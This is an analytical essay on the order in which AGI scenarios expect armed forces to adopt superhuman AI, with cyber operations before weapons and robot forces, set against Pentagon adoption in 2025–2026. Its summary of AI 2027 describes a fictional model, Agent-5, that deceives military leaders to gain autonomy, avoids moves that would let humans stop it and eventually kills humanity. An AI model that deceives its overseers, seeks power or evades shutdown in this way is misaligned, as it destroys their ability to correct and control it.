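# Which military functions AGI scenarios expect to adopt superhuman AI first

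## The stages between a superhuman model and a military advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at most cognitive work. AGI scenarios describe how such systems might develop and what would follow, either as dated stories or as arguments. Many go on to superhuman AI, which does a given kind of cognitive work better than the best human experts, and several describe what armed forces would do with it. The first uses are usually done on computers: breaking into networks, analysing intelligence and drawing up plans. New weapons and robot forces come later. In these scenarios, even the early uses have very large military consequences, some within this decade. Whether those consequences could arrive on schedule depends on what must happen before a capable model can change the military balance.

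### Forecasts, arguments and recommendations

Few people write these scenarios, and most of them come from the AI world. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story of the late 2020s, one period at a time. They kept asking "what would happen next", scrapped the result and started over many times, and they warn that "much of this is guesswork". Kokotajlo directs their organisation, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, and used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The staff biographies on the project's *About Us* page list forecasting, chip production, AI policy and advocacy, but no military career. Defence analysts have also taken up the subject, and researchers at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* use studies and games to examine whether military capabilities built on AGI would be feasible and effective.

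*AI 2027* is a forecast with dates, so it can fail because the technology arrives late, even if its account of the consequences is sound. Lateness cannot refute a conditional argument, which has the form "if AI could do this, that would follow", but such an argument also gives a planner no idea when to act. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. Ten years at that rate would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 the science would be where planners had expected it to be around 2130. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues do not predict that this will happen, and they decline to predict timelines at all.

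Some scenarios are meant to recommend or test policies, not to forecast or make arguments of this kind. The AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It sets out what the US and Chinese governments should do to delay superintelligence. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five futures, from a new slump in AI to an explosion of machine intelligence, so that officials can test a policy against each. The dates in such documents are design choices and provide little evidence about when anything will happen.

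### Military functions

A military function is a kind of work that armed forces do. Cyber operations involve breaking into an opponent's computers to spy or do damage, and defending one's own. Intelligence analysts turn images, intercepted messages and reports into judgements about what an opponent has and intends. Planners compare ways of using forces and work out the movements and supplies each would need. Weapons researchers design new equipment. Combat is the use of sensors, vehicles and munitions against an enemy.

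In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls its defence department, launched seven projects. They include simulation, software agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it), and a competition to discover new ways of fighting with AI. Another project aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Two more cover office work: GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, and a scheme for building administrative agents. Most of these projects are work on computers, so the department's priorities roughly match the order in the scenarios.

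### Five stages, and one example

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of the field (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three events that forecasters often conflate: a capability exists somewhere, people use it in products and workflows, and it measurably changes society. For armed forces, it is useful to split the second event into three, which gives five stages.

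1. Existence: a model with the capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that trained it.
2. Access: the armed forces have permission to use it, on a system secure enough for the work.
3. Integration: technicians connect it to the data, networks, equipment and procedures the force uses.
4. Fielding: trained units have working equipment in useful numbers, including whatever they need to act on the model's output.
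5. Strategic effect: an opponent's options change. Either a different side would now win a war, or the opponent no longer dares to do something it would have dared before.

A model might find camouflaged mobile missile launchers in satellite images more reliably than any human analyst, but at first its developers would know this only from test images. Sarma and colleagues caution that the broad, real-world capabilities of most concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. Finding a launcher in a test set is different from finding one that its crew is trying to hide in a wet forest.

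Getting a new model onto military networks can take months. The Department of War's memorandum set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The ChatGPT case is an imperfect test of the 30-day target, because admitting a company's product for the first time is harder than updating one already there. But images of an enemy's launchers would often be classified, so the imagery model would need a further approval for classified work. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise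 procurement so that they could adopt advanced models faster, according to a law firm's summary (Crowell, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*).

A force can also lose access to a model it already uses. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. A unit that had built its procedures around one company's model would have to test and connect a replacement.

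For the imagery model, integration means that pictures reach it within minutes of the satellite's pass and that its findings appear on the screen of someone with authority to act. Somebody must also decide how many false alarms are tolerable. The memorandum's rules suggest that integration is difficult partly because the department's components still do not share data readily. It orders every component to hand over catalogues of its data within 30 days, which an earlier memorandum had already required nearly five years before, in May 2021. Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not law.

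The next stage is fielding. If the launchers stay in one place for forty minutes and the nearest missile takes an hour to arrive, they will be gone before it lands, even if the model located them correctly. To use the model's output, the force needs enough drones or missiles close enough to arrive in time, and crews who have practised acting on a machine's report. The Department of War concedes part of this when it tells its commands to redesign their tactics around AI and not simply add AI to what they already do.

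Even a force that can find and hit launchers may not change the opponent's options, because the opponent may build decoys, move its launchers more often, dig tunnels or buy more launchers. If these measures work, the model succeeds at its task but has little strategic effect. It has a strategic effect only if the measures fail and the opponent's leaders, concluding that their missiles would not survive the first day of a war, drop a plan they would otherwise have carried out.

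### The case for software first

One reason to expect early adoption in computer work is that, once a developer has trained a model, anyone with the file and enough computers can run another copy without building a new factory. Another is that analysts, planners and cyber operators already work on networked computers, where the model can work too.

GenAI.mil shows that access to a model can spread much faster than a new vehicle or missile. The Pentagon opened ChatGPT and Grok to about 3 million military and civilian workers at the start of September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). By late that month, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) puts heavy use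 at roughly one in six of those with access. None of these figures measures whether the work improved. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 believed they had become 20 percent faster but were 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but users' impressions remain a poor measure of military value.

Superhuman AI may be developed for computer work before other tasks, which would be another reason for militaries to adopt it there first. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has progressed more on problems with clear right and wrong answers. They describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in narrow areas, and give cyber security as their example.

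A model can be copied at once, but each running copy occupies chips, and a force that wants thousands of copies working day and night must have those chips available. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to turn its computing to national purposes after a political decision to do so. A country with vast commercial data centres might still do badly in a crisis against one that had already integrated its computers with its armed forces.

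### The doubt about the later stages

The development of superhuman models may speed up enormously without a matching speedup in their fielding or strategic effect. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Many other interviewees also thought adoption would decide AI's military impact. OpenAI published this view, which gives it some weight because the company supplies models to the Pentagon and has no obvious interest in playing down what a model alone can do.

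Sarma and colleagues recount that American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions shifted power toward the countries that adopted a technology widely, which were not always the ones that invented it.

However, sufficiently capable AI might help to install itself by writing the connecting software, adapting to each organisation's habits, training crews in simulation and redesigning production lines. Sarma and colleagues treat this possibility as one of the main cruxes of AGI forecasting. They doubt that present-day evidence can settle it, because today's systems differ so much from the ones in dispute. AI seems more likely to help in this way with integration, which is largely software and paperwork, than with fielding.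 A planning model can speed up the design of a missile factory, but builders still have to wait for concrete to set, and crews need to train together.

Strategic effects can also come early, because an opponent can react to a capability it merely expects. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits grow gradually, a state that is behind has little reason to attack the leader's AI programme, but if it expects an abrupt and decisive jump, attacking first becomes more attractive. Similarly, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players in RAND's crisis games who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Belief in a software advantage could thus change what states are willing to do before anyone has fielded a new capability. That effect would be dangerous, and it is not the victory that scenario writers have in mind.

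### The effects that scenario writers expect

The largest of these is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected the means by which writers expect a state to obtain it, drawing on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* and on RAND's work about "wonder weapons", among others. Their list has seven items:

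- new weapons of mass destruction
- defences good enough to stop a nuclear attack
- biological weapons
- cyber attacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate
- large, tightly coordinated drone swarms
- automated industry that multiplies production
- "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy

Such a state could then force all other AI programmes to stop. Other writers expect sabotage of a rival's programme much earlier in the race. Pruet and colleagues add better submarine detection and the ability to plan further ahead than an opponent.

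Of the seven items, only the cyber attack and perhaps the fog-of-war machine are mainly software. The others need laboratories, factories or launch sites, so anyone arguing that early adoption will be decisive must either rely on cyber operations or explain how the hardware could be ready in time. Amadori and colleagues also describe a school of thought that expects AI to take over many human tasks, in some versions nearly all of them, without giving any one state military technology that prevails over everyone else's.

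### What a scenario can show about dates

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the methods behind AGI forecasts: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. They present the review as a synthesis of other people's work. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They rate each kind of signal by how consistent and independent its evidence is. They give a "High" rating to growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift toward earlier dates. They rate predictions of a specific year "Low" because AGI has not arrived and no forecaster has a record of predicting it.

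AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave much later dates when a question covered the use of superhuman machines as well as their existence. Their median answer for when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, it was 2116. The wording of the questions explains part of the 69-year difference, and expectations have since moved much earlier.

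In a scenario like *AI 2027*, the uncertainty of each step compounds. Its defenders point out that because it spells out the intermediate steps, critics have to name the one they disbelieve. Sceptics answer that a chain of plausible steps can still be implausible as a whole, and they are right mathematically. If each of the five stages has an 80 percent chance of happening by its date, given that the previous one has, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would speed its own adoption is in effect claiming higher odds for the later steps, and it is fair to ask them for reasons at each one.

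Sarma and colleagues recommend treating scenarios as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, as serious enough to prepare for whatever their exact probability. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story because it considers this the last moment "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

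## The order and dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain leads American AI with a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has less computing power and runs a few months behind. The story has two endings, both of which lead to new weapons. They split in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which some researchers suspect of working against them. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending.

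### From the first contracts to the command networks

In AI 2027, Agent-1 is a good hacker in late 2025, because the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also teaches it to break into systems. The Department of Defense does not begin contracting directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis, and research and development until late 2026, and bureaucracy and the procurement process make integration slow. The contract is an Other Transaction agreement, which avoids many of the Pentagon's usual procurement rules. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they have little confidence in this detail and chose it only to be concrete.

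This prediction has two versions. In the original PDF, dated 3 April 2025, the department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain. On the scenario's website, the department "quietly but significantly" scales up its contracting. A first contract would fulfil the original wording, but the web version implies that some contracts already exist and requires them to grow substantially.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 and is keeping it from the public. About fifty government officials know what it can do, ten of them from the Department of Defense. The company formally presents the model to the government in February, and officials care most about cyberwarfare. Agent-2, the first model to impress the armed forces, is slightly worse than the best human hackers. Its military value comes from the number of copies, because OpenBrain can run thousands at once, and together they find and exploit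 weaknesses faster than defenders can react. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 the same month, and the President retaliates with cyber attacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage.

By August 2027, defence officials are taking seriously some questions that were hypothetical a year earlier, such as whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against hacking. The President wonders whether it is safe to connect the models to military command networks. According to a footnote, nobody has yet done this with the latest models, and the government has only tried older ones in data analysis and surveillance. The scenario reaches a superhuman AI researcher in the same month, so military use is already well behind what the company has. When the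 White House wants a way to destroy Chinese data centres, it asks the Pentagon to plan "kinetic attacks", meaning strikes with physical force. These would have to use existing weapons, because the story has given the Pentagon no new ones by this date.

### New weapons in both endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain has Agent-5 by November 2027. The model is far better than any human at AI research and secretly pursues its own ends. It asks for more autonomy, arguing that it could then help with defence research, carry out untraceable cyber attacks on China and win the arms race, and the committee agrees. A month later, military leaders consult Agent-5 directly, and separate groups of its copies handle classified matters on extra-secure machines.

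In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist "whatever China can produce within a few months". The few months could be the time Agent-5 needs to deliver or the time China has to produce. Either way, the promise comes from a deceptive AI that wants more power, so it is weak evidence of what Kokotajlo and colleagues expect. Agent-5 convinces the generals, who put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

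Both countries then create special economic zones, where governments waive ordinary regulation and AI plans the factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 both countries have new arsenals, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new intercontinental missiles and new interceptors.

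In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning is easier for humans to follow. By February 2028 one of these models, Safer-3, outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the President asks its advice on geopolitics. He decides to race China, and OpenBrain starts turning car factories into robot factories. By May the new special economic zones are running, and the Pentagon gets first choice of the robots they produce. Most of the robots go to factories and construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. The scenario calls this a robot army, much smaller but much more advanced than human armies.

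The robot army appears fifteen months after the February 2027 briefing, and the arsenals of the race ending appear after about two years. Even on this very fast schedule, hardware trails hacking by more than a year. Oddly, weapons come sooner in the slowdown ending, which projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, about half a year before the race ending reaches that rate. One reason may be that Agent-5 prefers reliability to speed, since a rash move could let humans stop it. The difference also suggests that the hardware dates are only approximate.

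AI 2027 gives dates for fielding these weapons but never shows them tested in a war between the United States and China. In both endings, the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty and the arms race winds down. The treaty in the race ending is a sham, and in 2030 the AI that it creates kills humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the slowdown ending, drones assist a bloodless coup in China around 2030.

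### Five military uses, sorted

AI 2027 attaches a list of five military ideas to Agent-5's promise and calls the list very incomplete. The table sorts the ideas by what each would need besides a capable model.

| Use | Mainly software or hardware | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea drones that find and follow nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once | Hardware | Perhaps a few thousand drones, by the scenario's own guess |
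| Small attack drones that need no radio signal, launched in swarms at data centres and bases from a few kilometres away | Hardware | The drones, computers small enough to fit inside them, and spies to smuggle them in |
| Analysis of military intelligence | Software | Access to the data that agencies already collect |
| Command and control | Software | Links to the forces, and commanders willing to follow the advice |
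| Espionage and counter-espionage, including hacking, surveillance, recruiting sources and interrogation | Mostly software | Access to targets, and people for some of the recruiting and interrogating |

Three of the five items on the list are wholly or mostly software, but the list dates from 2028, when Agent-5 is also promising weapons. Before August 2027, the scenario describes only trials of older models in data analysis. *AI 2027* therefore puts hacking before other software uses. Full-scale use of AI in intelligence and command comes roughly a year after officials first value AI for hacking, at about the same time as the weapons programme.

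The entries for intelligence and command also rest on different kinds of support. For intelligence, Kokotajlo and colleagues point to a real backlog. The United States collects vast quantities of data on its enemies, close to a million people work in its intelligence community, and a model could pay more attention to each item. For command, they imagine Agent-5 proving itself the best American strategist in every wargame and simulation, but these may not resemble a real war.

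According to a footnote to the slowdown ending, large AIs in data centres control the new robots over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller onboard AI that is smart enough for most simple jobs. A smuggled drone that needs no signal would have the same limit. It could be a formidable weapon, but the superhuman model that designed it would not be flying it.

### Why hacking comes first

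Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story, expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. He gives his own reasons in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten: AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking requires no laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

Alexander is comparing hacking with bioterrorism, which limits what his argument can prove about armed forces. The number of hackers matters for crime, but a government can run thousands of copies of a hacking model even if few people share its aims. The point about supplies applies better, because an undersea drone needs a factory just as a biological weapon needs a laboratory. But it does not separate hacking from intelligence analysis or war planning, which need no laboratory either. Alexander's only reason for putting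 hacking ahead of other computer work is the rapid progress in coding. He could have added that success is easier to check in hacking than in war planning, because an intruder either gets in or does not, and that Pruet and colleagues observed that AI has advanced most on problems with clear right and wrong answers.

He also expects that once AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will face intense pressure to step in and will come to treat AI companies somewhat like uranium miners. This begins in the February 2027 chapter, where cabinet officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, but the President settles for stricter security terms in its Pentagon contract.

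The same essay helps to explain why the hardware comes later. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and the time it takes to build factories and change regulations to slow automation. *AI 2027* largely rejects the first claim. In the story, smarter AI researchers make better use of existing chips and reach superintelligence in about a year, without waiting for new factories. Alexander describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". He adds that companies would probably release few models during this period, because they would rather use their chips to speed up research. That would delay military access as well.

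One objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments, so smarter researchers would soon run short of them. Alexander accepts that this would slow progress but denies that it would prevent the rapid rise. He relies partly on a survey in which most AI researchers said that a team of AI assistants would speed up their work somewhat, even with no extra computing power. This is weak evidence for a one-year rise to superintelligence. If the objection is right, factories and armies would have more time to adopt each generation of models, and the gap between software and hardware would be smaller than in the scenario.

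### The late-2026 prediction against events

The Pentagon signed up AI companies much sooner than it does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI won an award in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published, and in July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to leading American AI companies. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that these went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions. OpenAI's award was an Other Transaction agreement, as Kokotajlo and colleagues had guessed. However, the Pentagon hired four rival companies and announced the awards publicly, whereas the scenario has a single supplier.

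The government may spend far less than a contract's ceiling. The contract-tracking site HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as worth up to $1,999,999, about 1 percent of its $200 million ceiling, with a possible end date of June 2027. Even the full $200 million would be small beside OpenAI's annual revenue, which was running at about $20 billion when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The original wording of the prediction came true more than a year early. It is harder to judge from such sums whether contracting has grown "significantly", as the web version requires.

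All three kinds of work in the prediction have real counterparts. In cyber, Jack Poulson reported that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command after hiring the command's former chief, Paul Nakasone. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to help cyber defenders. Intelligence agencies moved earlier. Poulson found that Anthropic had worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, three years before the scenario's first Pentagon contract. In research, the Pentagon's research and engineering office made the June 2025 award to OpenAI.

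The Pentagon is also paying AI companies to help it "avoid strategic surprise" from the next generation of models, according to contract language quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the claim behind this dubious. She pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such models should help build safeguards.

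The scenario leaves out the most widespread use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Department of War had 80,000 AI users that month, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Two months later, the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the number above one million, and by the start of September Fortune (2026) was reporting 1.7 million. According to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, blamed the low early figure on confusion about where to find AI tools, what they were for and which rules applied.

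Much of this is office work. DefenseScoop describes the platform's purpose as reducing drudgery, and CDAO (2026) announced in June that it would move a tool for searching department policy onto the platform. By number of users, administration was the first military function to adopt the leading companies' models on a large scale. This fits the general idea that software comes first, although administrative use would not alarm an opponent.

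AI 2027 was partly right that integration would be slow. Gemini reached a million people in two months, which is fast for any organisation, but they only got access to an assistant on unclassified networks. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for the same platform on 9 February 2026, but it took nearly seven months to arrive.

In AI 2027, procurement rules delay the armed forces, but OpenBrain never refuses them a use. In 2026, a supplier's terms of use became an obstacle, and the Pentagon lost a supplier it had already integrated. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Gov was the only language model successfully deployed on classified networks. Anthropic's contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons with no human in the kill chain. According to BISI's *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, the government classed Anthropic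 as a "supply chain risk" when it refused to remove restrictions on certain military uses. OpenAI then reached its own agreement for classified work, and, as Vincent reported, the Pentagon prepared to move off Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces some of the terms the government accepted. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much this restrains the Pentagon depends on who can change the rules. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a critic who saw nothing in the published terms to stop the department from changing its policies later. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says its contributors knew of no statute specifically on autonomous weapons,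 only department policy.

OpenAI also says that it will not put its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those inside a vehicle or weapon), because the models might then be used in autonomous lethal weapons. Analysts and planners can still use the models over a network. The military therefore has a contractual reason, as well as a technical one, to adopt AI in software first, though the Pentagon could seek a model for drones from another supplier. The smuggled drones on the scenario's list work without a signal, so they would need the kind of deployment that OpenAI rules out.

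### The authors' revised dates

When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. AI 2027 places the arrival of a superhuman coder, a system that does any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer but faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the team, had a median estimate of 2030. In the story, the progress from there to AI that eclipses humans at everything takes most of 2027. The team thought it could happen up to five times slower or faster. If all of that year's progress took five times as long, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031 and the robot army in 2032 at the earliest.

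For a while the evidence favoured later dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. In July they raised the 65 percent figure to roughly 75 percent.

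The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly in August. A much larger change followed on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent in their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team.

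AI 2027 puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. Its authors' current forecasts are close to those dates. All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

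The revision depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler methods, some of which do not use METR's figure, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The general direction of the revision is therefore more credible than any particular month.

These dates are for what models can do, but the scenario's hardware dates also depend on assumptions about factories and armed forces. The slowdown ending allows about three months between the first converted car factories and a robot army. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he is sceptical of his co-authors' view that superintelligence could convert industry in about a year. By comparison, the Pentagon needed more than six months in 2026 to add one finished chatbot to a platform it was already running, though a superintelligence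 might manage the work far better than people do.

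## The order in Situational Awareness, RAND's work and Superintelligence Strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* ten months before *AI 2027* and attached far fewer dates to his military claims. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. He expects superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also expects explosive progress to spread from AI research to other cognitive work, robotics, science and industry, and the 2030s to bring a century's worth of science and technology in under ten years.

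### Aschenbrenner's two arguments for dominance

The chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, contains two arguments that superintelligence would give one side complete military dominance. The arguments require leads of different lengths.

Situational Awareness argues that weapons research by billions of AI scientists and engineers would advance military technology by decades in a few years. Aschenbrenner compares this to an army going from horses and rifles to tanks, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, then to stealth and precision weapons, with each step taking a couple of years. A lead of one to three years could then be decisive.

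The other argument needs a lead of only months. Possessing the first superintelligences, "even before being broadly deployed", might be enough, because they could hack an opponent's armed forces and shut them down. He also lists engineered bioweapons and a limited swarm of drones that threatens every opposing leader. Both need some hardware, though much less than an army. Elsewhere in the series he suggests that AI could design a pathogen and pay a person in bitcoin to make it.

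Some arithmetic shows why he needs the second argument. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, the rate that Pruet and colleagues assume for undersea sensing. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of progress, but a three-month lead equals only two and a half. Weapons two and a half years more advanced would not normally decide a war between large states, so a lead of months matters only if the leader's AI can do something decisive without waiting for new weapons. Hacking is the obvious candidate.

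Situational Awareness explains hacking less than the other military uses it describes. It says that "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme" could deactivate an opponent's military, but not which systems the scheme would reach, how long they would stay down or what the attacker would do in the meantime. It goes from the existence of a model to its strategic effect without discussing access, integration or fielding.

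He is more cautious about hardware. He used to think robotics would hold everything else back, and now expects it to cause a delay of a few years at most. Researchers would have to fix the remaining problems in the robots' software, test it in the physical world, which is slower than simulation, and build the first robots before robots can build factories. He also expects society to resist rapid automation, but thinks competition might force governments to remove the obstacles to military production.

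On these assumptions, if superintelligence arrives between 2028 and 2030, a state with a lead of two or three years would have, by roughly 2030 to 2033, designs 20 to 30 years ahead of its rival's. At least part of the delay for robots and factories would add to that time. *AI 2027* has a much faster timeline, with a robot army about three months after the first car factories convert.

Aschenbrenner also offers an answer to the problem of integration, in a footnote about company revenue. He says that fitting today's models into an organisation's procedures takes tedious work, but that a more capable model could learn the existing procedures as a new colleague does, and that humanoid robots could eventually work in factories that nobody has redesigned. This is plausible for offices, but a new colleague in an intelligence agency still needs a security clearance and access to the files, however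 intelligent that colleague is.

### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner's evidence for the value of a technology lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers usually want to have three to five times the numbers of dug-in defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the Iraqi dead at 20,000 to 50,000. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, early stealth, sensors, night sights and aircraft.

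The Gulf War is good evidence that a large lead in working equipment can outweigh numbers, but poor evidence about how quickly a lead in research becomes a lead in equipment. American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs over Vietnam two decades earlier, and the F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981. The coalition spent about five months assembling its forces in the region and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks. It had therefore completed every stage up to fielding before the 100-hour ground war began.

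Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner anticipates this objection and thinks a superintelligent power could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sneak in and sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Almost all of this requires enormous quantities of hardware. He also mentions switching off all nuclear weapons remotely, but only as an example of a new kind of technology that might be possible. His argument about nuclear powers therefore depends on the functions that arrive last.

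*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 blog post, checks the forecasts to which Aschenbrenner attached dates and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response he expected. This matters for military access because he expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, while in 2026 the Pentagon still rents models from companies. His claims about war cannot yet be checked in the same way because they apply only once superintelligence exists.

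### Sabotage before superintelligence

In another footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that there will be "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before they produce a physical advantage such as drone swarms or missile defence. This is in some tension with his argument that the first superintelligence could win by hacking, since a rival would have time to strike only if the first superintelligence had not already won that way.

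*Superintelligence Strategy* bases a policy on the same incentive. The 2025 paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Its main concern is a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could reshape world affairs on its own terms. Amadori and colleagues place the paper in what they call the dominance doctrine and quote its claim that the monopoly would come from "intelligence recursion", meaning AI that improves AI, and from superweapons.

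Recursive self-improvement is supposed to turn a small lead into a permanent one. Once AI does most AI research, a developer's progress depends on how good its AI already is, so the leader pulls further ahead every month. AI that designs better chips might even overcome shortages of chips or energy. Theft is a weakness in this argument. Aschenbrenner thinks that if security stays as poor as it was in 2024, China could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and start its own intelligence explosion. That would erase most of the lead at once, although China would still need the computers to run the model.

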